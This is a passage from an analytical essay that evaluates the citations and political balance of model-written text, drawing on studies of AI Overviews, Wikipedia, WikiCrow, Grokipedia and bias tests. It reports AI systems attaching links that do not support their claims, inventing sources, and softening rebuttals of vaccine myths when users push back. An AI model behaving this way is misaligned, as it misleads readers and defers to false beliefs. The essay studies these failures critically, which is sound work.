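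That is plausible, but a report based on two searches probably also makes fewer and simpler claims than one based on 150, so the experiment compares different claims as well as different amounts of reading. The experiment also seems to have been small. The paper doesn't give the number of citations, but the figures for Opus 4.6 with 50 tool uses are exactly what 48 and 30 out of 49 would produce. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main test, where the leading models typically used their tools between 73 and 211 times, than in any of the limited runs with 10 or more uses. For these reasons, the size of the effect is less believable than its direction.

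### Right answers with the wrong links

Far more people see citations in Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries at the top of its search results, than in research reports. The *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's republication of the resulting article, reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but that among the correct answers, the share not fully supported by the linked websites rose from 37% to 56%.

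Webb (2026) explains in Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, that the team could compare the support for both versions' answers on only 158 searches, because it needed an overview each time and links to passages it could locate. The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers to those searches, not only of the correct ones. Accuracy in this subset rose from 89% to 94%, so the links failed to fully support about 42% of correct answers in October and 60% in February. This rise of about 18 points is close to the reported 19 and is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 158 searches, the true rise could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points.

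Google objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that contains some wrong answers. Its spokesman, Ned Adriance, said the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate is bound to be higher than in everyday use. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers.

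These objections weaken the claim that 9% of AI Overviews are wrong. They matter less for the finding on support, because Oumi compared answers with the linked pages, not with the benchmark's answer key, and asked both versions the same questions. A more serious problem for that finding is that Oumi checked only the passage each link pointed to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page.

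The study used models for nearly all the judging. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was used to grade whether answers were correct, and Oumi's HallOumi++ to check whether the passages supported them. People checked only a small sample by hand, though the result covers thousands of claims. Webb reports that on 25 accurate overviews HallOumi made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negative ones. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and the post that describes the study offers readers free credits. HallOumi++ is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

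Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions. An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and a link supports it if the linked page contains the answer's claims. Google told the *Times* that Gemini 3 by itself was wrong 28% of the time in the company's own tests, and that AI Overviews, which also draw on the search engine, were more accurate. So the model can answer many questions from what it learned in training. If it relies more on that knowledge and then adds links to pages on the subject, its answers can become more accurate even as the links support them less often.

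A linked page can also contradict the claim it is attached to. When someone asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction. A link can also support a claim that is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first in a hot dog eating championship he had made up. A day later, Google listed him as the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist and cited that victory.

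Support may have fallen only because the answers made more claims. Oumi counted an answer as fully supported only if the passages backed every claim in it. Across 1,609 searches with Gemini 3, the answers contained about three claims each, and the passages supported 67% of the claims. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, 45% of answers with two claims would be fully supported, but only 30% of answers with three. So if Gemini 3 made more claims per answer than Gemini 2, the share of fully supported answers would have fallen even if its links were just as good. The share of individual claims supported with Gemini 2 would settle the question, but Webb doesn't give it.

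In his figures for Gemini 3, the linked passages supported about 68% of the claims in overviews that answered the question correctly and about half of those in overviews that got it wrong. A supported claim is therefore somewhat more likely than an unsupported one to come from a correct overview. Every overview in the sample had links, so their presence doesn't help a reader tell the correct overviews from the wrong ones.

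Someone who wants to know whether a particular AI Overview is among the 9% that are wrong would have to click on the links, and more than half the time the links don't fully support the answer. More people got a right answer in February than in October, which is a fair defence of AI Overviews as an answering service, but not of citations as a marker. Even the first defence is limited because, as The Decoder points out, the study didn't compare AI Overviews with what people would have learned from ordinary search results.

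### Whether the model used the source

Outsiders can hardly test directly whether a model used the sources it cites. Webb says that nobody outside Google can be sure what text Gemini receives before it writes an overview, and that it may use sources it doesn't list. The nearest thing to evidence comes from dead links. In the study by Rao and colleagues, four OpenAI models produced roughly 110 dead links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. If those addresses had come from real search results, a few should have belonged to pages that had since disappeared. For OpenAI's deep research agent, by contrast, 65% of dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign of real retrieval, but a model that reproduced old addresses from its training data would produce the same result.

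Even when a source supports a claim and readers can click through to check it, it can still matter whether the writer used the source. A writer who starts from a claim and then looks for a link only needs a page that agrees. Some studies of bus lanes will have found that shops gained and others that they lost, so she can find a page for either conclusion. Onweller and colleagues mention methods that add citations to a text after a model has written it. A post sourced this way could pass the existence, topic and support tests on every link and still give a false picture of the evidence.

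The optimists' suggestion that a model can do the reading for its user therefore holds only if the model revises its claims to fit what it finds. Researchers could test this by giving a model pages that contradict what it learned in training, or what the user has asked it to argue, and checking whether it changes its claims or only its links.

### How accurate people's citations are

People get citations wrong too. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the reference numbers in medical articles "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Since then, researchers have compared thousands of statements in medical journals with the sources cited for them. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the author has paraphrased.

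*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. About half of the errors were major and half minor. The studies' estimates varied widely, and the lowest was 6.7%. A 2017 recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, put the figure at 14.5%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and 32,000 quotations, and still described citations as often inaccurate.

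If a quarter of citations in medical journals are wrong, the other 75% support their claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well, with 77%, and the other leading models scored between 39% and 69%. If the true human error rate is 14.5%, all the models did worse than the journals. The comparison is rough because people judged the medical citations and a model judged the others. Medical authors also pick a few sources for important statements, while the research agents had to find links for almost everything they wrote.

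Citations did not always support their claims before people used models to write, even in peer-reviewed medicine, and neighbourhood groups were presumably worse. If the citations from a model with search support 77% of its claims, and a neighbour posting about bus lanes would otherwise cite nothing or misremember a headline, her post may well improve when the model writes it, as the optimists expect. None of these studies tested that comparison, because none checked links in ordinary people's posts.

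Model-written citations help much less with ranking posts, which works only if worse posts have fewer citations. A doctor who misquoted a trial had usually found the paper, which took some knowledge of the field. Jergas and Baethge attribute less than a sixth of quotation problems to indirect references, where an author cites a paper that only passes on someone else's finding. A model's user needs no knowledge of the field, and for most of the models Onweller and colleagues tested, the links looked almost equally good whether or not the page supported the claim.

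Model-written reports also contain far more citations. At the human error rate of 25%, an article with 20 references has about five bad ones, which a determined reader could find in an afternoon. At the same rate, a deep research report with 113 links has about 28, and someone who asked for the report to save time is unlikely to check every link.

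## What happened when model-written articles entered encyclopedias?

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires the source cited for a claim to contain that claim. In 2025 Wiki Education, which trains students and other newcomers to write for the encyclopedia, found that model-written articles could fail this requirement badly.

### Wiki Education's review

Wiki Education brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff saw more and more text with signs of chatbot use, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can restyle accurate text, but Wiki Education wanted to know whether this text was accurate. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* recounts how the organisation's technology chief, Sage Ross, ran the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects model-written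 text. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month checking them.

Only 7% of the articles, or about 12, cited invented sources, which was fewer than expected. The sources were usually real and relevant, but more than two-thirds of the articles contained claims that did not appear in the cited source. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

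Wiki Education had been spot-checking newcomers' work since ChatGPT came out, but mainly to confirm that the sources existed. Even if all 12 articles with invented sources also failed verification, that check would have caught only about one in ten of the failures. Clicking the links wouldn't have helped much either, because they mostly led to real publications on the right subject. Most of the edits that staff eventually removed had looked acceptable at first.

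Someone who writes from a source knows which passage each sentence came from. A checker has to find that passage, and if it doesn't exist, she may have to read the whole source to be sure. Even then, the claim may still be true, so she has to look for another source or delete the sentence. Wiki Education's staff concluded that they could have researched and written the articles themselves in far less time. They moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to stubs and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then blocked several of those deletions, although staff considered the articles entirely made up.

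When an editor saves time by using a chatbot, someone else usually has to check the result. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put in enough effort that others don't have to clean up after them. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models made complex Wikipedia tasks easier to start but left the editors using them to verify the results. Experienced editors knew how to do this, while newcomers often had to make the same judgments before they had learned how.

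### How much the review can tell us

Staff checked only articles that Pangram had flagged, and they knew it had flagged them. Wiki Education reports no matched check of unflagged articles by human writers. It says in its July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that a flag is correlated with a strong likelihood that the text will fail verification. That may well be true, but showing a correlation also requires the failure rate among unflagged articles, which neither post gives.

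A student who got some facts from a chatbot, looked them up and rewrote them in her own words would probably have escaped detection. The 178 articles therefore probably overrepresent people who pasted in whole paragraphs, and they are weak evidence about people who used a model carefully. Wrongly flagged human writing is a smaller concern. Pangram sometimes misclassified bibliographies and outlines, but when researchers tested it on students' edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, it classified all of them as human.

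The chatbots students used between late 2022 and mid-2025 were also older, and some probably couldn't search the web. Wiki Education warns that its findings may not hold for later models. The research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better than failing on nearly every cited sentence, although most still left a large share of their claims unsupported. Students writing for a course may also be less careful than volunteers who chose their own subject.

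Students could use the same chatbots without these problems if they didn't use them for drafting. In autumn 2025 Wiki Education asked seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students called AI helpful, for instance for finding sources or gaps in existing articles. None reported using it to draft text. These are students' own accounts, and nobody checked whether using AI improved the articles.

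### The July update and Wikipedia's ban

Since mid-2025, Wiki Education has told participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, and it emails those whose edits Pangram flags. It expected about 25% of participants to add model-written text to live articles in autumn 2025, based on the earlier trend, but Pangram flagged only 5%. According to the July update, the share of student-added content that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%, most of it in drafts and exercises. Some students could have learned to disguise their text, which would account for part of this drop. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much model-written text Pangram misses.

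When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source paragraph behind every claim. If the participant can, the text may go back in.

A study by Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Robert Cummings and Ross may eventually show how chatbots affected the quality of students' articles. So far, Wiki Education has shared only the study's results on how often Pangram flags student work and how well it recognises text from before ChatGPT.

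English Wikipedia's volunteers have tightened their guideline on writing articles with large language models. It used to prohibit only using a model to write new articles from scratch, and it now prohibits using one to generate or rewrite any article content. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates the decision to 20 March 2026 and quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about model-written text. Editors may still use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance, and to suggest refinements to their own writing, if it adds no content. They need to be careful even then, because a model can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. Style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions, since some people naturally write like a chatbot.

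More than 40 editors discussed the proposal, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, also worried about AI agents, which can edit around the clock. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

### A system that reads before it writes

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, had published much better results for model-written articles in 2024. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from scientific papers. It searches for papers, splits them into passages and ranks the passages by relevance. A language model then summarises each top passage in relation to the question and scores its usefulness. PaperQA2 writes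 its answer from the best summaries. If it has too little evidence, it can search again or follow citations to other papers.

The team used PaperQA2 to build WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow combines PaperQA2's answers to questions about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. The team generated 240 articles on genes that already had a proper Wikipedia article and sampled statements from both versions. Experts graded the statements without being told which version they came from.

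| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements graded | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Share of cited statements with support | 86.1% | 71.2% |

This is strong evidence for the optimists. The model-written articles had more citations than the human ones, and the citations were better. The team classed 10 of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements and 16 of Wikipedia's 42 as misplaced references, where another source in the article probably supported the claim or the citation was too broad. If all of these counted as supported, WikiCrow would still have a higher share of supported statements, at 92% to Wikipedia's 82%.

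But FutureHouse was testing its own system on a subject that suits it. Genes have a large scientific literature, and articles about them can all follow the same outline. Wikipedia's gene articles probably get less scrutiny than its articles on presidents or wars. The team describes WikiCrow as more accurate than Wikipedia, but the graders checked only whether sources supported the statements, not whether the statements were true.

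A WikiCrow article took about eight minutes to generate and cost $4.48 on average. At that price, 178 articles would have cost about $800, far less than a month's work by half of Wiki Education's staff. So cheaply produced articles can have reliable citations, at least on a subject like genes.

The grades for Wikipedia also provide a rough version of the human comparison that Wiki Education lacked. About 29% of the cited statements in the human-written gene articles were unsupported. If these errors were spread at random, an article with only five cited statements would have an 82% chance of containing at least one. More than two-thirds of the flagged student articles contained unsupported claims, but ordinary Wikipedia articles might do no better. The more unusual finding is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles. An error rate of 29% would almost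 never produce that by chance, although one very careless human author could.

Giving a model sources to read isn't enough to match WikiCrow's results. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) tests a simpler system that retrieves web text and writes from it. It attached citations to about 94% of its sentences, but its citation precision, which measures how many citations support the text, was only 63%. In FutureHouse's tests, PaperQA2 answered significantly fewer questions correctly without the step in which a model summarises and scores each passage. Using a weaker model for this step was worse than leaving it out.

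### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI used a model to write a whole encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which it launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told the chatbot Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, and "add, modify and delete".

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of these articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. Slightly more than half carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. Overall, Grokipedia cited twice as many sources, but they were less reliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors, who keep a list of 880 sources whose reliability they have often discussed. Sources rated generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while those rated generally unreliable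 made up 5.4% and 2.9%. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

At least one blacklisted source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia articles. That ninefold difference is partly because Grokipedia articles have more citations, and so more chances to include a blacklisted one. Blacklisted sources made up about 0.1% of all citations on Grokipedia and 0.04% on Wikipedia.

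Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though he and Mantzarlis did the study independently of it. Measuring Grokipedia against a list made by Wikipedia's editors also favours Wikipedia, and Musk rejects those editors' judgment. But when Triedman and Mantzarlis used reliability scores based on outside experts' ratings, highly rated websites again made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia (21.3%) than in Wikipedia (27.4%).

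*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles with their Grokipedia versions from September 2026. In this sample, Grokipedia had about 258 citations per article, against 337 for Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were also longer, so the gap per thousand words was proportionally wider, at 22 citations against 34.

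This may be consistent with the earlier audit, because the samples differ and Grokipedia has changed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia's first version was much wordier than the next. There, the typical article without a Wikipedia notice was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart, judging by its outline. An article could therefore have twice as many citations as its counterpart and still have fewer per word.

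The two audits also seem to disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that the academic share of citations was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work rather than the website hosting it, so a scholarly book scanned by the Internet Archive counted as academic. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on that site or on Google Books. Grokipedia relied more on think tanks and advocacy groups, and its share of user-generated content, such as tweets and personal blogs, was almost five times as high as Wikipedia's. The sources were classified by a language model, and human coders often disagreed on the hard cases, so small differences between similar categories mean little.

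Neither audit checked whether the sources supported the claims. The type of source doesn't settle this, since a tweet can be good evidence of what somebody tweeted and a journal article can be cited for something it never mentions. PolitiFact came closer to testing support. Its reporters looked at places where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's and found additions that the citations didn't support, additions without references, and misleading or opinionated claims. A journalistic review like this is better at identifying kinds of errors than at measuring how common they are.

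*LLMpedia* (2026) checked Grokipedia's claims against Wikipedia and the web. The share of false claims was more than twice as high as in an encyclopedia that the paper's own researchers had a model write without looking anything up. The comparison isn't independent, because the researchers produced one of the two encyclopedias, but it is a reason not to assume that being able to look things up makes a system more accurate. *LLMpedia* suggests that Grokipedia may have rewritten the text it retrieved without working out what that text referred to.

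Errors may also last longer on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, where a reader who finds a bad citation can usually remove it. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest corrections, and DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing those suggestions without notice.

### What the number of citations leaves out

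In the sample from September 2026, Grokipedia articles had about 21 more citations for every extra thousand words. Article length alone explained two-thirds of the variation in the number of citations on Grokipedia, compared with about 40% on Wikipedia, so a long reference list on Grokipedia mostly indicates a long article.

The proportion of text with citations is also a poor guide to how well the sources support it. WikiCrow cited sources for 96% of its statements and the simpler retrieval system for 94% of its sentences, but support was 86% for WikiCrow and 63% for the simpler system. Wikipedia's gene articles cited sources for only 86% of their statements, with 71% support. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different tests.

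How each text was produced explains more. WikiCrow wrote from passages that a model had already screened for relevance. Students who pasted in a chatbot's answer had no such passages, and the chatbot may not have had any either. Grokipedia drew on outside text, but nobody had to check before publication that each source supported its sentence.

Wikipedia's ban is based on how articles are written, so it would exclude WikiCrow's articles as well as the ones students pasted in. That would be a loss if systems like WikiCrow become common. The rule still makes sense for volunteers who can't check everything, because proving that an article is unsupported can take longer than writing it.

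A ranking system has only the finished text to work with. A detector like Pangram could help estimate how someone produced that text, but it doesn't measure whether anybody read the sources. It would probably flag many well-sourced WikiCrow articles and miss a chatbot answer that a student had disguised. Wiki Education's request for the source paragraph is a better test, because a student who worked from the source can answer it in a few minutes, while one who pasted in a chatbot's text has to read the source first.

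## Is model-written text more balanced, and is the balance warranted?

Balance is harder to check than a citation because no single passage can show that a text treats a dispute fairly. People also mean different things by balance. They may mean neutral wording, without loaded terms or insults; coverage of opposing positions as well as the text's own; or weight, with each position given as much credence as the evidence for it deserves.

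This invented post does well on wording and coverage:

> Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is a sensitive subject. Many parents report changes in their children soon after the injection, while health authorities maintain that the vaccine is safe. Families should consider both perspectives.

The post is misleading, even though nothing in it is rude and its author could defend every factual statement as true. Large studies have repeatedly found no link between the vaccine and autism, but a reader who didn't know that would think the question was open. Someone who wrote "The vaccine doesn't cause autism, and anyone who says it does is an idiot" would give the evidence the right weight but fail on wording and coverage. A system that ranked posts by markers of balance would probably place the misleading post above the accurate one.

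Evidence can't settle every dispute. Whether 16-year-olds should vote depends partly on what people think voting is for, and a fair text on that subject has to present both sides properly. Most of the encouraging results about models come from questions like this one.

### Statements for people who disagree

The optimists' best experimental evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes joint statements for divided groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

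In a typical session, about five people in the UK each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. One language model drafted many group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treated those predictions as votes in a simulated election. The members then ranked several of the statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which the group then ranked.

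To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators got some training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine wrote about 20% more words, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

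People can prefer a statement for reasons other than balance. The paper's abstract lists "unbiased" among the qualities on which the machine did better, but the detailed results are less favourable. The 155 outsiders who rated the statements found the machine's clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view. So the machine did about as well on coverage as a trained amateur, but in seconds rather than several minutes.

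Tessler and colleagues also measured the minority's influence on the text. They used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreement and disagreement, then calculated how far the statement leaned towards each camp. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority position, and the first statements gave that position a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the group's criticisms. The measure is rough, since a person's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. Still, it is evidence that the statements didn't simply reflect the majority's view.

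An average can hide groups in which the minority lost badly. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the machine's majoritarian voting rule can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, and calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every group. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that Habermas never said people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a machine that bears his name and searches for the most acceptable statement may work against his idea of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer the general worry by saying that a group statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where they still disagree.

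The machine, though, balances people's opinions. If two of five members believe something false, a statement that gives their belief 40% of the weight fairly summarizes the group's views but not the evidence. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. When they ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, they left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. The share who agreed that the country should try to reduce its prison population still rose from 60% to 75%. That change may well have been reasonable, but nobody had checked the claims that led to it.

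A text that every side accepts as a fair account of its views is very useful to a neighbourhood arguing about bus lanes. The people involved can judge for themselves whether it represents their views fairly, but they can't settle whether shops on streets with bus lanes sold more in the same way.

### Equal help for both sides

Companies that build models also test them for political balance, though their definitions of balance vary. The main test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of Republican healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of Democratic policy. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to grade the answers.

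A pair of answers gets a good score for even-handedness if both show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A separate score measures how often answers acknowledge the other side, for example in sentences with "however" and "although". The third score measures refusals, which were rare. Meta's Llama 4 had the highest rate, at 9%.

| Model | Even-handed between the paired requests | Acknowledges the other side |
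|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic's text gives no exact figures for Gemini and GPT-5 in the last column, but it lists the other four as the models that acknowledged opposing views most often.

The most even-handed model in the table was among those least likely to mention the other side. A model can treat its users equally by writing a vigorous, one-sided essay for a Republican and an equally vigorous one for a Democrat, though neither essay is balanced. This is a good policy for a writing assistant, but people on social media see one essay at a time, and someone whose friends all vote the same way may see ten essays for one side and none for the other.

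Asking a model for equally strong evidence on both sides also makes sense only when the research supports them about equally. Anthropic's prompts include requests to say what research supports a position or to evaluate the evidence for it. If the research mostly favours one side, honest answers should be unequal, and a strict grader would mark the model down for that. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but none of the three scores measures accuracy.

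OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades each answer for language that dismisses or amplifies the user's view, political opinions that the tested model presents as its own, one-sided coverage, and unjustified refusals. The result is a score between 0 (no bias) and 1. OpenAI's older models scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

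OpenAI counts coverage as biased only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. This is more careful than requiring both sides of everything, because a model doesn't lose points for leaving out the view that vaccines cause autism. But the rule also exempts the requests that matter most for ranking. If someone asks ChatGPT to make the case against bus lanes in a reasonable tone and posts the result, the test doesn't count the missing arguments as bias. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the scores don't reflect which sources a model chooses.

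OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably concern recipes, homework and code. If one in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones, which is still low but a hundred times the published figure.

Both companies rely on models as graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning,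 and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A platform that used such a model to find neutral posts would miss some and let some extreme ones through.

These tests compare models with each other, but the optimists need a comparison between models' answers and what people post about the same subject. The models' answers would probably be more balanced in wording, and perhaps in coverage when nobody has asked the models to take a side.

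### Sounding neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans, rather than another model, judge the answers for slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw less of it. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, despite the company's claims of neutrality. xAI's Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test later that year. The two tests may have used different xAI models, but they also measure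 different things. A model can help both parties equally when asked for arguments and still sound liberal when asked for its opinion.

One answer in the study, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, was an argument for abolishing the death penalty because human life always has value. It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. These were real gaps that people could notice without specialist knowledge.

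When the researchers then told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased, rated them as higher quality and said they would trust them more. These answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer presented strong arguments from both sides, so at least some of the improvement was real.

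But the judges in this study were ordinary readers, and a short instruction was enough to make the text seem more neutral to them. The same instruction would do this for the post about vaccines and autism. Hall told Harrison that what users see as neutral may not be correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to take priority over how slanted an answer seems. He and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers, where he thinks people might see even a plain statement of the facts as biased. If they do, companies that train models to please readers across the political spectrum will have a reason to make settled questions sound open.

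### When the evidence favours one side

Journalists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A reporter who quotes one scientist who accepts human-caused climate change and one who rejects it follows a familiar rule of fairness but misrepresents a field in which nearly everyone agrees. The standard reference is *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 article by Boykoff and Boykoff about coverage of global warming in leading American newspapers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) cites it for the warning that two-sided reporting of a settled question weakens the public's sense that experts agree.

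Repetition may affect even people who know better. In the experiments in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, about nine in ten participants accepted that humans are changing the climate. Seeing a sceptical claim one more time made it seem truer even to people who accepted the science. A false-balance article repeats such claims by design, and so does the balanced post that a model writes for someone who has heard a rumour about vaccines.

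Journalists can instead give each position space or emphasis in proportion to its evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes two ways to do this in a broadcast debate: inviting more guests who represent the consensus, or warning the audience beforehand about false balance. A written text can state how strong the evidence is on each side.

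Experiments suggest that this kind of context helps, at least when readers see it first. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested a mock news article that set mainstream climate scientists against contrarians. Participants first read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree, an explanation of how the tobacco industry had used false balance to confuse people, or both. The researchers conclude that exposing a misleading technique reduces its influence, and cite earlier work in which learning of the consensus made most people more likely to accept climate change.

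In the repetition experiments, a sceptical claim gained credibility from being repeated even though most participants already knew which way the evidence pointed. So ending a balanced post with a sentence about the weight of evidence may not fully undo the effect of repeating a sceptical claim. Leaving out a claim that didn't need repeating may do more good.

Cheon tested whether models produce false balance, using 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Some prompts concerned established facts, and others contained a myth that the user claimed to believe. The user's attitude ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. If the models tended to agree with users, they should have said "there are two sides" more often as the user became more sceptical.

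A grading model gave the responses false-balance scores close to zero, whatever the user's attitude. Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, and in Llama's answers about climate change these were almost three times as frequent when the user was strongly sceptical. Because phrase counts also measure markers, Cheon had a separate judge compare pairs of answers without relying on the counts. The judge chose the answer to the sceptic as firmer in 63.6% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance.

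The exceptions are worrying because they involved vaccine myths and persistent users. When a sceptical user repeated myths about vaccines, Llama's rebuttals became less assertive, although its rebuttals of climate myths had become more assertive. When the user kept pushing for five turns, Llama rejected climate myths more firmly but stated the underlying facts less firmly. Cheon tested only a modest number of items in the longer conversations. The models are also much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots, and we don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

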